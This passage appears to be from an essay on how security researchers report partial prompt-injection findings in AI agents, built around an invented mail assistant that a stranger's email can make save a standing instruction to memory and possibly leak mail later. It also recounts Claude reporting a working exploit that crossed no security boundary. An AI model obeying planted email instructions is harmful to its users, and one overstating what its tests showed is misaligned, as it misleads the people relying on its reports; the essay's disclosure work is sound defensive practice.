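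A full demonstration could still be the better choice for everyone if it makes the vendor much more likely to act. It would cost the researcher $6,000, but the vendor would have to check it only if the researcher found a leak. Under the starting assumptions, the extra cost is worthwhile if the demonstration raises the chance of a fix by at least 18 percentage points. A demonstration could have that effect if the vendor doubts the harm, but not if the vendor considers the behaviour intended.

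### What surveys of bug hunters show

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues studied what puts people off bug bounties. They asked 56 hunters to list the factors that affected them, had 159 hunters rate those factors, and interviewed 24. They used the ratings to estimate a weight for each factor. For any two factors, dividing the first factor's weight by the sum of both weights gives the probability that a hunter rates the first above the second.

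Among 16 challenges for bug hunters, poor responsiveness had the highest weight (0.130), followed by dissatisfaction with the vendor's response (0.120). Fear of legal threats had the second lowest (0.028). By these weights, a bug hunter would rate poor responsiveness as a bigger problem than legal threats about 82% of the time.

Two people interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said they may not report potential bugs, to avoid disagreements about scope. This is direct evidence that some potential bugs may go unreported, but the researchers caution that their interview counts do not measure how common a view is. They began collecting data in 2019, before companies sold agents built on large language models. They also studied active bug hunters, so they would have missed people who gave up after one bad experience.

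Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of people who test AI agents. Evidence about them comes mainly from disclosure notes in their papers and from individual complaints, all written by people who chose to publish. It is therefore unknown how many partial findings go unreported, or why.

### Unpaid work

Hunters in the survey by Akgul and colleagues rated money as the greatest benefit of bug bounties (0.191), with learning close behind (0.170) and altruism much lower (0.062). But eight interviewees said other things mattered more to them than money, and one reported bugs regardless of payment because "I just want to make companies secure." Hunters also listed menial work, including setting up test accounts, as a challenge.

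The lack of pay is a good reason to refuse to build a $6,000 demonstration, but a weaker reason to withhold a partial report, since the expected loss of $140 is worth less than two hours' work. Some projects already depend on unpaid reports. Node.js' *Discontinuing Security Bug Bounties* announced that the volunteer-run project could no longer pay for reports after an outside fund paused its support, but the project still accepts them.

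New rules meant to reduce spam have made reporting harder for researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes several. The platform Cantina requires a deposit with each report and refunds the deposit on rejected reports that it considers good-faith efforts. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment.

Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model in which expert researchers take part only if their expected reward covers the costs of searching and of complying with such rules. In one example, a 36% increase in the compliance cost reduced the number of experts from about 26 to 9. The example shows how a fairly small extra burden could deter many people who were only just willing to take part, but Oyama and colleagues chose its values for illustration, not as a forecast. Attackers avoid this burden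 because they don't submit reports.

### A "Not Applicable" closure and its effect on reputation

A researcher on HackerOne may fear that an incomplete report will damage their record. Each account starts with 100 reputation points. An accepted report adds 7, an "Informative" closure changes nothing, "Not Applicable" subtracts 5, and "Spam" subtracts 10. HackerOne limits how many reports a researcher with a low score can send.

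The effect is largest for beginners because HackerOne also calculates signal, which its *Signal and Impact* defines as average reputation per report. A researcher with one accepted report has a signal of 7. One "Not Applicable" closure would cut it to 1, and a second would cut it to –1. For someone with ten accepted reports, one such closure would cut signal only from 7 to 5.9.

That can block access to a programme. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum signal of 1.0, and since 19 February new researchers without a signal have had to contact the security team through Slack instead. Other programmes allow researchers below their threshold up to three trial reports under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. The researchers must then wait 90 days, or less if the programme accepts one of those reports.

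Reporting a partial finding does not have to lead to a penalty. HackerOne's *Report States* reserves "Not Applicable" for reports that contain no valid reproducible issue and demonstrate no security implications. The hypothetical researcher can show a reproducible memory write, so "Informative" would be the fairer label even if the vendor sees no need to act. If the vendor asks for more information and the researcher can't supply it, the report closes as "Informative" after 30 days. The researcher can also withdraw the report without losing points until the vendor accepts it for repair.

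The programme still chooses the label, and its staff may trust some researchers more than others. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs that described very similar flaws but had different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, both had the same reputation.

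This doesn't prove that reviewers favour established researchers, because having a report accepted raises the sender's reputation, and the two reports in a pair could concern different products. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, Palo Alto Software fixed a flaw that the Kubernetes project dismissed because an attacker could not use it to change anything sensitive. Still, a beginner has reason to expect less benefit of the doubt when a report has a gap.

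A rejection isn't always final. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a report to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' data. The case was reopened after what Uzonyi calls a triage failure, given the highest priority and rewarded with $2,000.

### Duplicates

Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters considered duplicates, which usually earn no bounty, one of the bigger challenges. On HackerOne, a duplicate costs reputation only if the original report was already public or closed as "Not Applicable". A duplicate submitted before the original became public can earn 2 reputation points if the vendor later fixes the flaw.

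A researcher who delays a report to finish a demonstration risks someone else reporting the flaw first. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, points out that the other finder may be an attacker, who will exploit the flaw while the researcher keeps it secret. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which the chance of two parties finding the same flaw was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. Those figures predate current AI tools, which give many people the same help in finding the same flaws.

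A vendor may also mistake a new flaw for a duplicate. Thacker (2025), who hunts bugs in AI products, complains in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that some programmes treat all prompt injection reports as the same bug, even when the flaws need different fixes. Thacker recommends naming the action the product allowed. In the invented example, that action is an unauthorised memory write.

### Legal exposure

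Hunters ranked legal threats low in the survey, but this may be because they choose legally safer programmes. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees called programmes without a safe harbour risky, and six said they would not consider joining one. Eight recalled legal action against hunters. In *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, Munro (2026) lists legal threats and non-disclosure agreements among the ways organisations try to silence researchers.

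The legal risk of testing someone else's agent is harder to judge when the vendor's policy gives little guidance. Among AI vendors' policies that do not mention AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that only 36% had a section on legal compliance, and three-quarters of those sections named no specific law. Researchers may have to work out for themselves which laws apply.

Legal risk is usually a stronger reason against finishing a demonstration than against reporting what the researcher has already seen. The hypothetical researcher has used only their own test accounts. Further tests would add traffic and send data out of the mailbox, which some policies prohibit. A demand for proof can push a researcher to do something much riskier. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and reviewers closed reports as "Informative" because they wanted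 proof of exploitation that would have amounted to an attack.

Reporting a flaw identifies the tester to the vendor. Someone who may have broken the rules while testing therefore has good reason to get legal advice or approach a coordinator first, but this doesn't apply to a researcher who stayed within a published safe harbour.

### Adding to the noise

Some researchers may stay silent because they do not want to burden overworked security teams, and the people who receive reports do have grounds for complaint. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), based on two surveys and 17 interviews, found that maintainers' most challenging problems included pressure to review reports and hunters who cared more about money or CVE IDs than about security. Node.js tightened its rules after receiving more than 30 reports in a month, which was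 more than its team could handle.

Munro argues that floods of trivial and AI-generated reports keep valid human findings from getting attention. One of Munro's remedies is to report a common cause once instead of sending a thousand examples. The hypothetical researcher could therefore send one report about the memory write, however many emails can trigger it.

The concern about wasting a vendor's time is strongest for unverified reports. An AI tool can produce a hundred plausible attack scenarios from a product's documentation without testing any of them. GitHub's *Raising the bar* welcomes the use of AI tools but holds the researcher responsible for checking their output. A partial finding is less likely to waste the vendor's time if the researcher is honest about what has not been demonstrated.

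### Doubt that anyone can fix the flaw

A weakness can also be worth reporting when the vendor won't fully repair it, because a vendor can often limit what an attack achieves even if it can't stop the model from obeying planted text. Researchers do have reason to fear that a vendor can't or won't repair what they report, since Willison found that many of the flaws in Rehberger's reports were still open.

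Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. One of Thacker's examples is an assistant that reads mail and sends the attacker a summary. The fix is to require the user's approval before the assistant sends any message. In the invented example, the vendor could also have the assistant ask the user before saving an instruction from someone else's email.

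Such controls can't solve every case. Thacker describes an AI system that reads security logs and decides which threats should trigger an alert. If text planted in the logs makes it ignore a threat, there is no outgoing action to block, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the product. A report could still help the vendor decide whether to sell the system for that use.

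### The case against reporting every prompt injection

Michael Bargury takes the doubt about fixes further in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He is co-founder and technical head of the security company Zenity and showed attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot at the 2025 Black Hat conference, according to Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025).

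Bargury believes nobody can fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one malicious prompt, another will work, often on the same day, so calling the first one "fixed" gives users a false sense of security. Bargury thinks the risk comes from the vendor's decision to give an agent power, and that users need to see convincing attacks, which private reporting keeps from them, to judge whether they accept that risk.

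Bargury instead proposes treating malicious prompts like malware. Security teams share new malware samples, or digital fingerprints of them, without first reporting each one privately to Microsoft or Apple. Bargury still supports private disclosure of mistakes in an agent's architecture, because vendors can unknowingly make risky choices and can correct them.

The malware comparison has a weakness. A fingerprint lets defenders recognise a malicious file without giving anyone a copy of it. A fingerprint of a prompt would be of little use because an attacker can change a few words, and sharing the full text would let anyone try it. Unlike with personal computers, the vendor of an agent that runs on its own servers can also add a filter or restrict a tool for every user at once, and advance notice gives it time to do so.

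Disesdi Susanna Cox shares Bargury's premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes Cox's argument that publishing successful prompts makes people less safe because no patch exists. In Cox's view, an attacker can keep varying one published prompt until it gets past a system's defences.

Miessler replies that capable attackers can already automate this work, and that defenders benefit from knowing how attacks happen even if their controls stop only 50–90% of them. Miessler gives no measurement to support that range, and says an AI-assisted review of the wider debate had mixed results. Miessler also says the testers publish techniques but withhold prompts that worked against clients. This is a sensible compromise because it lets users learn about the danger without giving attackers a tested prompt.

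Bargury's argument is persuasive for yet another rewording of a known trick, from which a vendor learns almost nothing new. It doesn't justify silence about the invented assistant, which lets a stranger's email write to lasting memory. That is a flaw in the product's architecture, so by Bargury's own distinction, the researcher should disclose it to the vendor. The exact wording of the email is only supporting evidence.

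### What a researcher owes other people

One ethical position is that anyone who can prevent serious harm at little sacrifice to themselves should try to do so. The users of the invented assistant can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and the researcher can warn the vendor in three hours. Refusing to warn the vendor would mostly hurt those users. The objection that the vendor created the risk and profits from the product is a good argument for the vendor to pay for the warning.

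The duty to report becomes harder to defend if it recurs often. Someone who finds 50 such flaws a year would spend 150 hours writing unpaid reports. They could reasonably write shorter reports, cover flaws with a common cause in one report, or report only the most serious flaws.

A researcher who has a duty to warn the vendor doesn't also have a duty to do the vendor's engineering. In the example, the researcher would spend $6,000 to settle a question that the vendor can settle for $600, so it is fairer and cheaper for the vendor to run the test. A vendor that gets many bad reports and can't investigate every suspicion may set priorities and refuse a bounty, but the researcher still has no obligation to work for free.

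The researcher also has a duty not to waste defenders' time, which limits the duty to warn. Suppose an AI tool writes 100 unverified reports at no cost, each with a 0.5% chance of describing a real flaw that would cause $100,000 of harm. Testing them all would cost the vendor $60,000 and prevent an expected $50,000 of harm. The loss would be larger if the extra work delayed the repair of a flaw that someone had already observed. The researcher could avoid most of this waste by testing the claims before reporting them and discarding those that fail.

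## Writing, sending and timing a partial report

The researcher in the invented example has decided to spend three hours reporting what happened with the mail assistant. The vendor needs to know which parts of the attack the researcher saw and how to check the rest.

### What to put in the report

The opening should state how much of the attack the researcher has seen. Vendors have no common numbered scale for evidence, so "I saw the assistant save a stranger's instruction, but I haven't seen it leak mail" is clearer than "level 2". In *Security bugs*, part of the kernel documentation, Linux developers complain that AI-generated reports are often too long and invent theoretical consequences. They want reporters to stick to verifiable facts. A reporter who followed that advice strictly would leave out the possible leak, but it is the main reason the saved instruction matters, so it deserves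 a sentence that clearly calls it an inference.

For each step they tested, the researcher should give the number of trials and successes, the dates, the settings and the product version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that reports also need to say how the user reached the model, because a model such as Claude is available on its maker's website, through an API and inside other companies' products. If a hosted assistant doesn't show its version, exact times help the vendor look up what it was running. Session identifiers are even more useful, because the vendor may then be able to find the one successful save in its logs without reproducing it.

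Under the Linux developers' rules, a bug nobody can reproduce isn't a security bug. If an attack works only some of the time, the report should therefore include the number of attempts the vendor may need to reproduce it.

The researcher also has to measure how often an email works separately from the search that found it. Suppose they try 40 different emails once each and one succeeds. Neither "1 in 1" nor "1 in 40" describes that email's success rate, because the first ignores how the researcher chose it and the second mixes 40 different attacks. The researcher should choose one email, measure its success rate in new trials, and report how many others they tried.

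The report next describes the missing step and the easiest test that would settle it. In the example, the vendor can put the instruction straight into a test account's memory instead of sending about 14 emails to get one saved. At the 40% leak rate from the earlier cost estimate, six new sessions would have a 95% chance of showing at least one leak. But six sessions without a leak would rule out only rates above about 39%. Ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 sessions without a leak.

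The severity rating should depend on the result of that test. The researcher could rate the saved instruction as medium severity, rising to high if a later session sends mail without asking the user. A vendor that doubts the leak can then accept the medium rating without accepting the high one.

If an AI model helped to find the flaw, the report should explain how. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* recommends giving the prompt, the model and its version, the material and tools it could use, the number of runs, and whether anyone verified the result independently. The prompt can show whether someone asked the model for a real flaw or for anything that sounded alarming. The report still needs the steps for triggering the flaw, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. In a report about an agent, the researcher also needs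 to distinguish the model under test from the model that helped with the testing.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a suggested mitigation helps developers understand the bug even if it turns out to be wrong. An outside researcher usually can't test a change to a hosted assistant and should say so. The researcher should also be available after sending the report, since Linux developers may abandon a report if its sender can't answer questions or run further tests.

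### A working PoC that proves no breach

A PoC can run exactly as intended and still not show a vulnerability. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a LessWrong post, gives two examples. Its author asked Claude to look for a way to run an attacker's code through htmltree, a small Perl program, and told it to test any flaw before reporting it.

Claude built an attack, ran it and reported success. The attack required changing a setting that tells Perl programs where to find their components. Someone who can change that setting can already make other Perl programs load hostile code, so the attack gave them no new power.

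Claude's second attack replaced a file with a link to another file after the program had checked the file but before it read it. The program did follow the link. Claude called the check a security control and assumed there was a boundary for the attack to break, but according to the manual, the check only tests whether something is an ordinary file.

To avoid this mistake, a report should state what the attacker could do before the attack and what they can do after it. In the invented example, any stranger can already put text in the user's inbox. After the attack, the stranger's text is in a memory meant for the user's own preferences. If the vendor's documentation describes the memory that way, the researcher should quote it. Similar evidence about a product's design persuaded GitHub to reopen Guan's report.

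### A model report and a bad version

The researcher could send the following report. It is in plain text, as Linux developers prefer, and all its details are invented.

> **Subject:** An outside email can make the assistant save an instruction to memory
>
> **Summary:** The assistant saved an instruction from an outside account's email to its user's memory. I suspect that such an instruction could make it send private mail to an outsider in a later session, but I have not tested this.
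>
> **Observed:** From 9 to 11 November 2026, I sent emails between two of my own test accounts and asked the assistant to summarise the inbox. In 20 trials, I included a request for a harmless change to the summary, and the assistant made the change in 12. In 5 further trials, I included a request to remember a standing instruction, and it saved the instruction once. You may need 14 or more attempts to see this. I used the web version with default settings, which does not show a model version. I attach the emails, times and session identifiers for all 25 trials.
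>
> **Inferred:** According to your documentation, memory is available in every new session, so a saved instruction may affect later ones. I have not seen this happen, and no mail has left the account.
>
> **Easiest test:** You could put an instruction to forward mail into a test account's memory, then make ordinary requests in up to 29 new sessions. One message to the outside address would confirm the leak. No messages in 29 sessions would suggest a rate below about 10%.
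>
> **Severity:** I rate the saved instruction as medium. I would rate it as high if the assistant sends mail in a later session without asking the user.
>
> **AI use:** A model drafted 14 versions of the email. I chose one for each set of trials before I began counting, ran the trials myself and checked every log.
>
> **Possible mitigation:** The assistant could ask the user before saving an instruction from someone else's email. I cannot test this change. Users can switch off memory in the meantime.
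>
> **Disclosure:** I have not told anyone else. I can answer questions and run more tests until the end of January.

The same 25 trials could also produce this report:

> CRITICAL: Zero-click data theft through persistent memory poisoning
>
> I have confirmed a critical vulnerability that lets attackers steal all of a user's private mail. The attacker sends one email. The assistant permanently stores the malicious instruction in it and silently forwards confidential data in every future session. This could lead to fraud, identity theft and the complete compromise of a company. I have a working script. The CVSS score is 10.0. I will publish in 7 days unless you fix this.

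The saved instruction is the only part of this version that the researcher has seen happen, and even that is exaggerated, because one email usually isn't enough. The report gives no dates, settings or trial counts. The script may send the email and sometimes change the memory, but if the vendor runs it and no mail leaves the account, the vendor has good reason to reject the whole report, including the part that is true.

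A report like this may come from a researcher who trusted an AI model to write up the results. The Eclipse Foundation warns that AI-written reports can leave out uncertainty and failed attempts, and present inferences as facts.

### Choosing a recipient

The report on the invented assistant belongs in the vendor's security channel, because a stranger has changed something in the user's account. Safety channels often handle harmful content that a model produces for its own user, and a report sent there may get no useful response. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. The bounty programme of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) tells researchers to send model issues to the company's safety address. Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak there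 in October 2025, with screenshots, and received only an automatic reply.

If the application uses another company's model, the researcher should normally tell the application's vendor first, since the vendor controls the memory and the outgoing mail. The researcher should also tell the model's maker if the same email works in other products built on that model. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filing with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Eight hours of filing would cost the researcher $640, compared with $240 for writing the report.

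A non-disclosure agreement can also limit whom the researcher may tell. OpenAI and Anthropic both attach one to their bounties for jailbreaks that produce information about weapons of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants may warn a second vendor about the same jailbreak. CISA and its partners advise vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who suspects that several products share a flaw should read the terms before reporting the flaw.

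A coordinator is a better choice if the vendor doesn't reply or the flaw affects many vendors. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has room for a PoC "if possible" and lets the reporter enter "unknown" for the version number, so a researcher can submit a partial finding.

The US government opened another channel, Gold Eagle, in August 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). It validates reports of software flaws that AI has discovered and removes duplicates. But CISA tells people to keep using VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, for traditional disclosure (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). A flaw that a person finds in an AI agent would seem to belong in VINCE, because Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds.

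### FLARE-AI and the burden of long forms

Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI so that a researcher could write one report and send it to several organisations. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and coordinators. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

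The experts disagreed about how much a form should ask. People who report flaws wanted short forms and warned that too many required fields would lead to fewer reports. Recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw, rank it and send it to the right team. They also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to soon, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked about this.

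Longpre and colleagues propose a report form with six required fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The reporter can leave out contact details. Optional fields, including reproduction steps and statistics, bring the total to as many as 30. The form shows only the questions that fit the case.

The researcher in the example could complete all six required fields without having seen a leak. So could someone with an unverified report, which is a drawback of making the form easy to complete. None of the six fields records how much of the attack the reporter has seen, so the researcher should state that in the description and put the trial results in the optional fields.

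Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. One of its links leads to VINCE, where specialists review the report and can arrange disclosure with other affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could help someone who has tested one product but suspects others share its weakness. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage.

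### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a centre to pass standard reports to everyone a flaw affects. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would do more, but only for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them against a standard written with the AI companies' input. It would then notify every affected company and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them with money from the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks there were and how long they took to fix.

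Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies now grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate their severity. Agent vendors have the same conflict of interest when they decide that an attack is intended behaviour. A shared intake for reports, simultaneous notice to several vendors and public statistics would also be useful for agents.

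Agent vulnerabilities would be harder to grade than jailbreaks. An expert can often judge a jailbreak from the model's answer, but the harm a hijacked agent can do depends on each product's tools, permissions and settings. A clearinghouse for agents would need test accounts, connected services and the vendors' permission to attack them.

Those test accounts could be a clearinghouse's greatest benefit to people with partial findings. In the invented example, set-up and account fees make up $2,160 of the demonstration's $6,000 cost. A clearinghouse could spread those fees over many reports and run the missing step itself.

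Identity checks are less suitable for reports of agent flaws. They make sense when a report may contain instructions for a chemical weapon, but a report about a planted email is much less dangerous, and the checks would exclude people who want to stay anonymous. The plan also works only if companies agree to pay for the clearinghouse and accept its grades.

### How AI companies report flaws to others

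AI companies also report vulnerabilities that their models find in other people's software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a report typically includes reproduction steps or a PoC "where possible". Anthropic's rules for its own reports are in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | OpenAI, from September 2025 | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 |
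|---|---|---|
| Check before sending | A security engineer reviews every report | A human researcher has generally confirmed the finding |
| Deadline for publication | No fixed deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest, or when a patch appears if that is sooner |
| Extra time | Not specified | 14 days if the vendor is making progress |
| Vendor doesn't reply | OpenAI may publish or tell a third party | Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days |
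| Attacks already under way | OpenAI may publish | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Anthropic's bounty programme requires outsiders to supply a working PoC, but its policy for reporting flaws to other vendors doesn't promise them one. The difference is partly reasonable, because a vendor may find it easier to trust a company whose staff have checked the finding. OpenAI generally doesn't take part in bounty programmes when it reports flaws. Both companies check their findings before reporting them, so neither company's reporting policy is a precedent for sending unverified reports.

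Individual researchers could easily copy several of these practices. Anthropic labels flaws that AI discovered, suggests a patch when it can, and agrees on a pace before sending a project many findings. If the project's maintainers disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts their assessment unless it has evidence such as active attacks.

### Deadlines for an unconfirmed flaw

A publication deadline pushes a vendor to fix a flaw, so it makes little sense when the leak may not exist. The researcher could instead request the result of the missing test within 30 days. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors acknowledge reports within two or three business days. If the vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, the researcher could contact CERT/CC.

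The saved instruction can have an ordinary deadline because the researcher has observed it. Anthropic's current deadline is 90 days, and the new limits apply only to reports it makes from January 2027. A researcher could defend 45 days, but 90 would be more cautious, since the vendor may have to redesign how the assistant's memory works. If the vendor confirms the leak, both sides have a reason to move faster.

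### The cost of keeping a flaw secret

In April and May 2026, members of the oss-security mailing list debated whether embargoes still protect users. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, began *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* by asking whether flaws found with AI were worth keeping secret when others could easily find them.

In a later message, Stanley described the problems secrecy was causing these projects. Overworked teams were breaking embargoes by accident, and developers were using public AI services to work on reports that were still secret. Making reports public would let more volunteers help. Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau went further in the same discussion, writing that "Embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed while nobody acts.

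On 21 May Jacob Bachmeyer added that the work of keeping a flaw secret can delay the patch. Several reports of the same flaw might therefore be a reason to end an embargo early.

Linux developers have turned this view into a rule. Anyone who finds a kernel bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day. The kernel's security list received two or three reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day by March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

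Stanley also passed on colleagues' arguments for keeping embargoes. Some business contracts promise that an AI service won't learn from a customer's prompts. New data takes about six months to reach public models, which is longer than the 90-day maximum embargo in Stanley's projects. Searching for flaws with AI also takes time and money, though this argument has weakened as the cost has fallen. Someone posting for the company ROI AI said it was careless to publish vulnerability reports, and described using AI to collect flaws that engineers had explained in public. They thought it reasonable to develop a fix in public if the sensitive details stayed private.

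The case for immediate publication is weaker for a hosted agent than for open-source software. Volunteers can't repair the invented assistant, so publication would warn its users without speeding up the fix. Someone else could still find the flaw, which is why CISA and its partners say long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk. A short embargo is a sensible compromise. While it lasts, the researcher should avoid pasting the report into a public AI service to improve the writing.

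### What to publish and what to hold back

A public article should keep the report's distinction between observation and inference. If the leak is still untested, the article should describe it only as a possibility. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, users may never get a fix, so the article should tell them that a stranger's email can change the assistant's memory and that they can switch memory off.

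The researcher can explain all this without publishing the email. Even when Linux developers treat a bug as public, they ask reporters not to post the code that triggers it. The reporter mentions that the code exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. This delay matters much less for a hosted assistant, whose users have nothing to install. The researcher can still keep the email that attacked the invented assistant private after the fix, and share it with vendors that want to test their own assistants. A new confirmation screen may protect the invented assistant's memory without making its model any better at ignoring planted text, and the same wording may work on another company's product.

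## Whether reports without proof help the vendor

The vendor of the invented assistant has a report of one saved instruction and a suspected leak. Testing for the leak would cost about $600. That is a small expense for one report, but testing a hundred similar reports every week would cost about $60,000 a week. Most of the evidence on whether reports without proof help comes from ordinary software, because its maintainers have been receiving far more findings from people using AI tools since early 2026.

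That evidence suggests an unproven report helps if the recipient has time to check it and can do so with little effort. Mozilla asked for unvalidated findings on its Firefox browser in bulk and fixed most of them. The small team behind curl struggled even once most of the reports it received were accurate.

### curl before and after its bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives. The project opened a bug bounty in April 2019 and received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. The team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, and dismissed 311 as neither.

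Stenberg didn't mind the bad reports much at that time, because the team could reject the worst of them in minutes. Long, convincing reports that turned out to be wrong took far more work, and he wrote that the problem gets worse as the bad reports get better.

In 2025, the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe an AI-written report about a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg announced that bounty payments would stop at the end of January 2026. By then the project had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

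Report quality recovered within weeks. In April, Stenberg put the share of confirmed reports at 15–16% in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Many came with good code for reproducing the problem. Writing that code was once hard for reporters, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two".

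Ending the bounty may have helped, but more capable AI models came out at almost the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. Stenberg had hoped that ending payments would reduce the number of reports, but the number roughly doubled.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
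| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published |
| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 | 11% |
| Week ending 21 November 2026 | 8 | None |

*Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, gives the report frequencies for 2025 and April 2026. Together with the shares of reports that were confirmed, they imply that reports of real vulnerabilities in curl rose from less than one a month to nearly five. Reports that did not describe a vulnerability also rose, from about 14 a month to 25. Users were better off, but the team had more reports of both kinds to handle.

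Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on these reports and that his wife had said she was concerned about his hours. The project then announced that it would not handle vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August, except those from customers with paid support, according to OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*.

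Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this lets more people share the work, though each report takes as much work as before. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a known flaw. Newcomers have since proposed fixes for some of the public reports. The vendor of a hosted agent can't get the same help.

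Requiring a working proof of concept would have stopped many of the fabricated reports of 2025, but it would have done little to reduce the workload in late 2026, when most senders could supply one. The remaining disputes were usually about whether a real bug was a security problem.

### Mozilla's bulk intake

When Anthropic began looking for flaws in Firefox, three of its researchers checked the first one before reporting it. After they shared a few more hand-validated findings, Mozilla asked them to send all their findings in bulk without validating each one. Anthropic eventually submitted 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in the next version of Firefox.

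Only 20% of these reports described vulnerabilities, which is not much better than curl's share in its good years. But the reports came with test cases, inputs that Mozilla could use to make the browser crash. Anthropic had not established whether each crash could help an attacker, so these were partial findings. The case is good evidence for accepting reports without proof of harm, but weak evidence for accepting reports of flaws that nobody has observed.

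Mozilla's team said that minimal test cases, detailed PoCs and candidate patches helped it trust the reports. Keeping test cases minimal is important because a developer can understand a crash much faster from ten lines of input than from ten thousand. Anthropic also credits Mozilla with explaining which kinds of test case it wanted.

### What Anthropic's 94.2% includes

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The dashboard's figures for 2 November 2026 seem to show that AI findings are almost always right.

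| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, before anyone has sorted it. The "true positive rate" was 94.2% among the 6,376 findings reviewed by firms that Anthropic engaged. True positives include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that users can't normally reach. The firms judge each finding before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic warns that the firms may be wrong and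 considers the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure.

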